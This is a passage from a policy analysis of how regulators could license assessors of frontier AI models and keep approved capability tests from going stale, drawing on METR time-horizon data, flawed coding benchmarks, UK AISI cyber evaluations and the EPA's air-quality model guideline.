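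Requiring strict independence would shrink that group further, because people learn to test frontier models mainly by working for or closely with the companies that build them. In a hypothetical example, 100 people outside government can run a realistic attack on a replica grid, but 60 of them work for developers and another 25 used to and still own shares. A rule against any tie to the industry would leave 15.

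Most of those 25 could qualify if they sold their shares and waited a year before assessing their former employer. AB 1405 takes roughly this approach, restricting particular people and relationships without excluding everyone who has worked in the industry. An assessor who owns stock in one developer may also profit from a harsh report on a competitor, so a rule that covered only ties to the client would not address this bias.

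The FRONTIER Act's broad requirement that assessors be independent of the industry would defeat its own purpose if read literally. A licensed assessor that earned all its income from developers would depend on the industry for its survival. An assessor funded by donations might also depend on it if its donors owned shares in AI companies. The Under Secretary would have to decide which of these ties to allow, though paying assessors from a central fund would remove the need to allow direct payment by clients.

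Security is a further obstacle to new firms. An assessor may need access to the model's internal workings, records of misuse and descriptions of successful attacks to judge the safeguards properly. The FRONTIER Act would require the assessor to keep its unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. A thief who couldn't break into a large developer might be able to steal the same information from an assessor with 20 employees. But the plan an applicant must file does not have to cover information security, so the Under Secretary would need to add that requirement.

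Assessors could avoid holding the most sensitive material by working on the developer's premises, but the developer could then see which weaknesses they were testing. A secure facility outside the developer's control would be better, though a small firm could hardly afford its own. Assessors who draw on classified intelligence would also need security clearances, which a licence would not give them. Without government help, a skilled and honest assessor might therefore be unable to examine the most dangerous risks.

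## Whether approved methods can keep up with new capabilities

Even a skilled and honest assessor can report only what the approved test is able to measure. Once models complete nearly every task in a test, the results no longer separate a model that is just good enough to do so from one that is far better. If capability grows at a steady rate, a regulator can estimate when a test will reach that point:

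*months of useful life = D × log₂(C / h)*

Here *D* is the number of months capability takes to double, *C* is the highest level the test can measure, and *h* is the level of the best model today. The logarithm is the number of doublings between *h* and *C*.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR's tasks can measure up to about 16 hours, which is 2.2 doublings more. At four months per doubling, models should have reached that limit about nine months after GPT-5's release, in May 2026, but they reached it after about seven. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not measure any higher without adding new tasks. Only 5 of its 228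 tasks take people that long.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes, which alone puts the tests' predicted life between 4 and 12 months. METR later corrected a modelling error in its estimates, but lowering the starting figure by a fifth would add only about six weeks to the predicted life. The doubling time matters more. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, which implies a life of about 14 months, and 89 days since 2024, which implies about 6 months.

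Nobody knows which rate will hold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote in early 2026 that forecasts made a month earlier seemed much too conservative. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about eightfold between yearly reviews and 64-fold between reviews two years apart, roughly the interval at which Florida's hurricane modellers return for approval.

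That does not mean risk grows eightfold a year, because a time horizon measures success at self-contained computer tasks. In the power-grid formula, a longer horizon might greatly increase a criminal group's chance of success if long, patient planning was what the group lacked, but it might change nothing if the grid's own staff would have stopped the attack anyway. Similarly, novices in the laboratory trial gained little clear benefit from models that did well on written tests. The formula for how long a test will remain informative therefore does not estimate how long the public will remain safe.

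The measured time horizon also depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses different tasks and finds a similar doubling time, 4.8 months, but its estimate for GPT-5 is 14.5 hours, four times METR's figure. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when it revised its tasks. Under a legal limit of three hours, GPT-5 would have passed the earlier version of METR's test and failed the revised one.

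### How long recent tests lasted

Other tests of AI capability have also become outdated quickly. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, models must change real software so that it passes tests they cannot see. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Test | Released or recommended | Dropped or outgrown | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
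| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | February 2026, when OpenAI recommended it | July 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the recommendation | About 5 months |
| METR's expanded task set | January 2026 | March 2026, when a model reached its ceiling | About 2 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected edition | June 2026 | September 2026, when Epoch AI declared it saturated | About 3 months |

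SWE-bench Verified stopped being a reliable measure of frontier coding ability partly because of faults in the test itself. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like slowing progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them, and reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests or descriptions. A model that solved every problem except those roughly 82 would have scored about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidently because it had seen them in training. Epoch AI reviewed the test separately and now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

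A more careful approval process might not have caught these faults. Three software experts had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. In a safety test, rejecting correct solutions would make a dangerous model look weak, while accepting incomplete ones would make a weak model look dangerous. A regulator would need to know which error was more common before deciding whether to keep using the test while it was being repaired.

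The audit also gives some hope that approval could get faster. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the tasks, run the tests and find likely faults, which human engineers then checked. It says such flaws have recently become easier to detect. A regulator could use the same technique before approving a test and again whenever a new model produced odd results.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to revise its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities are growing, as well as its tests. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. A regulator who approved a test with room for three more doublings would have expected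 it to last two years based on the November estimate, but 14 months based on the February one.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable between models, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. A regulator that set a similar limit to keep using an ageing test could still track the trend, but would underestimate the danger.

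The same model can also improve between tests. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on corporate networks. If approval is tied to a model's name, a change like this could go unnoticed. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and AISI cautions that its results do not show how models would perform against real, defended systems.

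### What the FRONTIER Act says about outdated methods

The U.S. House bill would require each applicant for an assessor's licence to explain how its methods will "keep pace" with changes in frontier models. This is the bill's quickest way to update methods, because the assessor could replace a weak test itself. But the bill doesn't expressly say how the replacement would be approved. If the Under Secretary required fresh approval for each change, the assessor would have to wait before using the new test. Without that requirement, the Under Secretary would in effect have approved only a promise to choose good tests, and an assessor could replace a strict test with a lenient one.

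The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding that new technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete, and the bill provides no grace period for updating them. Suppose the only three licensed assessors all rely on tests similar to METR's, and a new model completes every test. Finding those tests obsolete would force the Under Secretary to revoke all three licences, and the largest developers would still be required to hire an assessor when none was licensed. An Under Secretary who foresaw this would probably avoid making the finding. The Under Secretary could soften the provision by writing rules that define a method as obsolete only when a better one exists and the assessor has had time to adopt it.

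The yearly review applies to the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, but the bill sets no schedule for reviewing the separate minimum requirements for assessors' work. Changing either would normally require the Under Secretary to publish a proposal and consider public comments, which usually takes many months. That delay is a good reason not to name particular tests in the rules.

Some of the bill's deadlines are much shorter. The seven-day limit for correcting an earlier favourable finding also applies when "emergent model capabilities" have invalidated that finding. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the assessor has another seven to judge it. The Under Secretary can also order extra assessments after serious incidents or significant changes to a model. Officials would therefore hear about a problem within weeks, but they would learn little from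 a second assessment that used the same outdated test.

The bill does not require a developer to wait for its assessor before releasing a model. The developer must publish its own risk assessment no later than the release, but the outside assessor's next report could be almost six months away. The Secretary of Commerce could stop the release only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, even if no working test exists. But a score beyond the top of the scale is not enough by itself to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

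If the department's published methods for final orders are out of date, a developer could challenge a final order in court by pointing out that its model passed the government's own test. The department would therefore need to withdraw outdated methods promptly or publish none.

### How air-quality regulators replace their models

Since 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published a guideline on the computer models that companies and officials use to predict air pollution. A company that wants to build a factory must show how its emissions would spread before it gets a permit, so it has to predict them before there are any to measure. The current text, Appendix W to Part 51 of the federal environmental regulations, is in EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024).

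The guideline lists preferred models. An applicant that follows the instructions for one of them does not have to prove that it is suitable. If the applicant changes the model in a way that alters the predicted pollution, the model loses its preferred status, so that status is tied to a particular version. The guideline also warns against assuming that the listed models are permanent or the only ones available.

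An applicant may use an alternative model if it can show one of the following:

- its predictions are within 2% of those from the preferred model;
- it performs better than the preferred model against measured pollution;
- no preferred model exists for the problem, and the alternative has passed scientific peer review, suits the problem in theory, has adequate data and is not inappropriately biased.

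A company seeking a permit cannot use a model biased towards underestimating pollution. The EPA's regional office decides whether to approve an alternative model, but it needs written agreement from a central Model Clearinghouse, which keeps any one region from becoming more lenient than the rest. Each approval covers one case, so the EPA can grant it without rewriting the national rules.

When every AI model can complete a test, the situation is similar to having no preferred model. An AI regulator could then let an assessor use a newer, expert-reviewed test on one AI model while it decided whether to approve that test for everyone. The other two routes are less helpful, because agreement with a test that no longer measures anything proves little, and AI assessors have no measured catastrophes to compare their predictions with.

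The EPA's formal revisions are far too slow for AI. EPA (2000) opened the process that led to AERMOD, now its main model for pollution within 50 kilometres of a source. EPA (2005) adopted AERMOD more than five years later and let officials accept analyses based on the old model for another year. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double more than 16 times between the proposal and the adoption. The EPA updated the guideline in 2017 and not again until 2024. It allowed a transition period of one year for most users in 2017 and three years for certain reviews of transport projects. The old model usually remains usable during these periods because the physics of smoke does not change.

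In 2018 the EPA shortened part of this process. Before that, outsiders could not try a change to AERMOD until the agency formally proposed it, and they then had only a month or two to comment. Now the EPA releases experimental "alpha" options early. "Beta" options have passed peer review and performance tests, and applicants can use them with special approval before the EPA issues the formal rule.

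An AI regulator could develop replacement tests in the same two stages, so that one was nearly ready when the current test became too easy. The EPA can publish the code for its air pollution models without changing how smoke spreads, but a developer could train its AI model on a published beta test. The regulator would therefore have to let a few trusted assessors try the new tasks privately.

### Expiry dates and early reviews

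An expiry date ends an approval automatically unless the regulator renews it, which removes the temptation to keep an outdated test because replacing it is too much work. The regulator could set the date with the formula, but should use cautious inputs. For METR's tests in August 2025, the upper end of the interval for GPT-5 (480 minutes) and the faster doubling time (89 days) would have put the expiry date three months away, compared with nine months using the central figures.

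A replacement test might not be ready in time, because harder tests take longer to build. To set the difficulty of a task, testers need to know how long it takes a skilled person. Timing three experts on each of 20 new 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work before any model attempts the test. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If an approval expires without a replacement, developers have no lawful way to meet the requirement, so officials will probably extend the old test's approval.

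Regulators can instead review a method early if there are signs that it may be failing. One sign is saturation, such as a model completing almost all of the hardest tasks. Others are an incident that assessors using the method had rated very unlikely, or a capability that the method never tested. With this approach, regulators don't have to forecast how fast capabilities will grow.

A saturation rule can give false alarms when a test has few tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time on such tasks would complete all six about a quarter of the time by chance. A regulator could require a repeat of the test before acting, or accept some false alarms because reviewing a test unnecessarily does less harm than missing a dangerous model.

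The regulator also has to learn of the result. It cannot rely on public trackers, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its measurements may come some time after a model's release or not at all. The developer usually knows first, so the law could require it to report a saturated test within days. A developer might still avoid the trigger by testing its model with a weak harness, which is a reason to count results from outside assessors too.

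### A model that outgrows its test after two months

In a hypothetical example, on 1 March a regulator approves a test of a model's ability to break into a replica power grid. The hardest task takes a skilled person 16 hours, and the best model has a time horizon of four hours. By the formula, the test should stay useful for eight months. But on 1 May a developer's new model completes every task. The assessor knows that the model's time horizon is probably above 16 hours, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200. The developer wants to release the model on 1 June.

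| Device | What happens to the test | Who decides | Can the developer release the model on 1 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill): assessor's updating plan | The assessor adds harder tasks | The assessor, unless the rules require approval | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: revocation | The assessor loses its licence if its methods are obsolete | The Under Secretary | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly review of framework rules | Nothing has to change for up to ten months | The Under Secretary | Yes |
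| A system like Appendix W | An applicant proposes a newer test for this model | The regulator, with a central body's agreement | Not until the regulator approves, if release needs a permit |
| Expiry after six months | The test remains valid until 1 September | Nobody, because the date is fixed | Yes, on the old test |
| Early review with an interim rule | The regulator suspends the test | The regulator, under a rule written in advance | Only as the interim rule allows |

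The FRONTIER Act is marked "yes" in the first three rows on the assumption that the Secretary does not issue an emergency order, because the bill's overall design lets developers release models without an assessor's permission. Approving methods faster would therefore give officials better information but would not by itself delay the release.

The expiry date works badly in this example because the model improved faster than expected. It would work better as a backstop, in case no single result was dramatic enough to trigger an early review.

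### Whether to presume that an unmeasured risk is high

Regulators need an interim rule for models that are too capable for existing tests to measure. One option is to presume that such a model's risk is above the legal limit until its developer shows otherwise. Without this presumption, a model with a time horizon of 12 hours might fail the test, while a stronger one that the test couldn't measure went on sale. The presumption also gives developers a reason to pay for harder tests before they need them.

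If a model is worth $5 billion a year to the public, delaying its release by three months costs the public $1.25 billion. If the danger is a grid attack that would cost $2 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if the model would have had more than a 60% chance of causing such an attack in those three months. For a pandemic that would cost $100 trillion, a chance of one in 80,000 is enough. The presumption is therefore much easier to defend for the largest catastrophes than for everything the FRONTIER Act covers, since the Act applies to damage of $1 billion or more.

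Even then, a delay achieves little if the developer releases the same model with the same safeguards three months later, because that only postpones the harm along with the benefits. The people who lose access may include network defenders, who AISI says already report significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Meanwhile, the developer could keep using the model internally unless the rule covered internal use.

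Air-quality regulators usually have options between full approval and refusal. Their guideline recommends that applicants start with a simple calculation based on pessimistic assumptions. If the factory stays within the limits under these assumptions, applicants can stop there. Otherwise, they can use a more detailed model or accept restrictions on how the factory operates.

For the power grid, the most pessimistic assumption is that every criminal attempt succeeds unless the safeguards stop it. With 20 attempts a year and a limit of one added attack in 100 years, the safeguards could be allowed to fail in at most about one attempt in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to make about 6,000 realistic attempts without a failure, which few developers could manage by 1 June. If the developer sold access only to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked, and this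 cut criminal attempts to two a year, the limit would be one failure in 200 attempts, and testers would need about 600 attempts without a failure.

The developer could then release the model to checked customers and offer it more widely once a harder test was ready. This approach doesn't require anyone to know how capable the model is, although the regulator would still have to judge how many criminals could get past the checks. The regulator would also need a deadline for replacing the test, or a delay could make a temporary restriction permanent. If it missed the deadline, it could extend the restriction for a fixed period by publishing its reasons, so the model would be neither released automatically nor restricted indefinitely.
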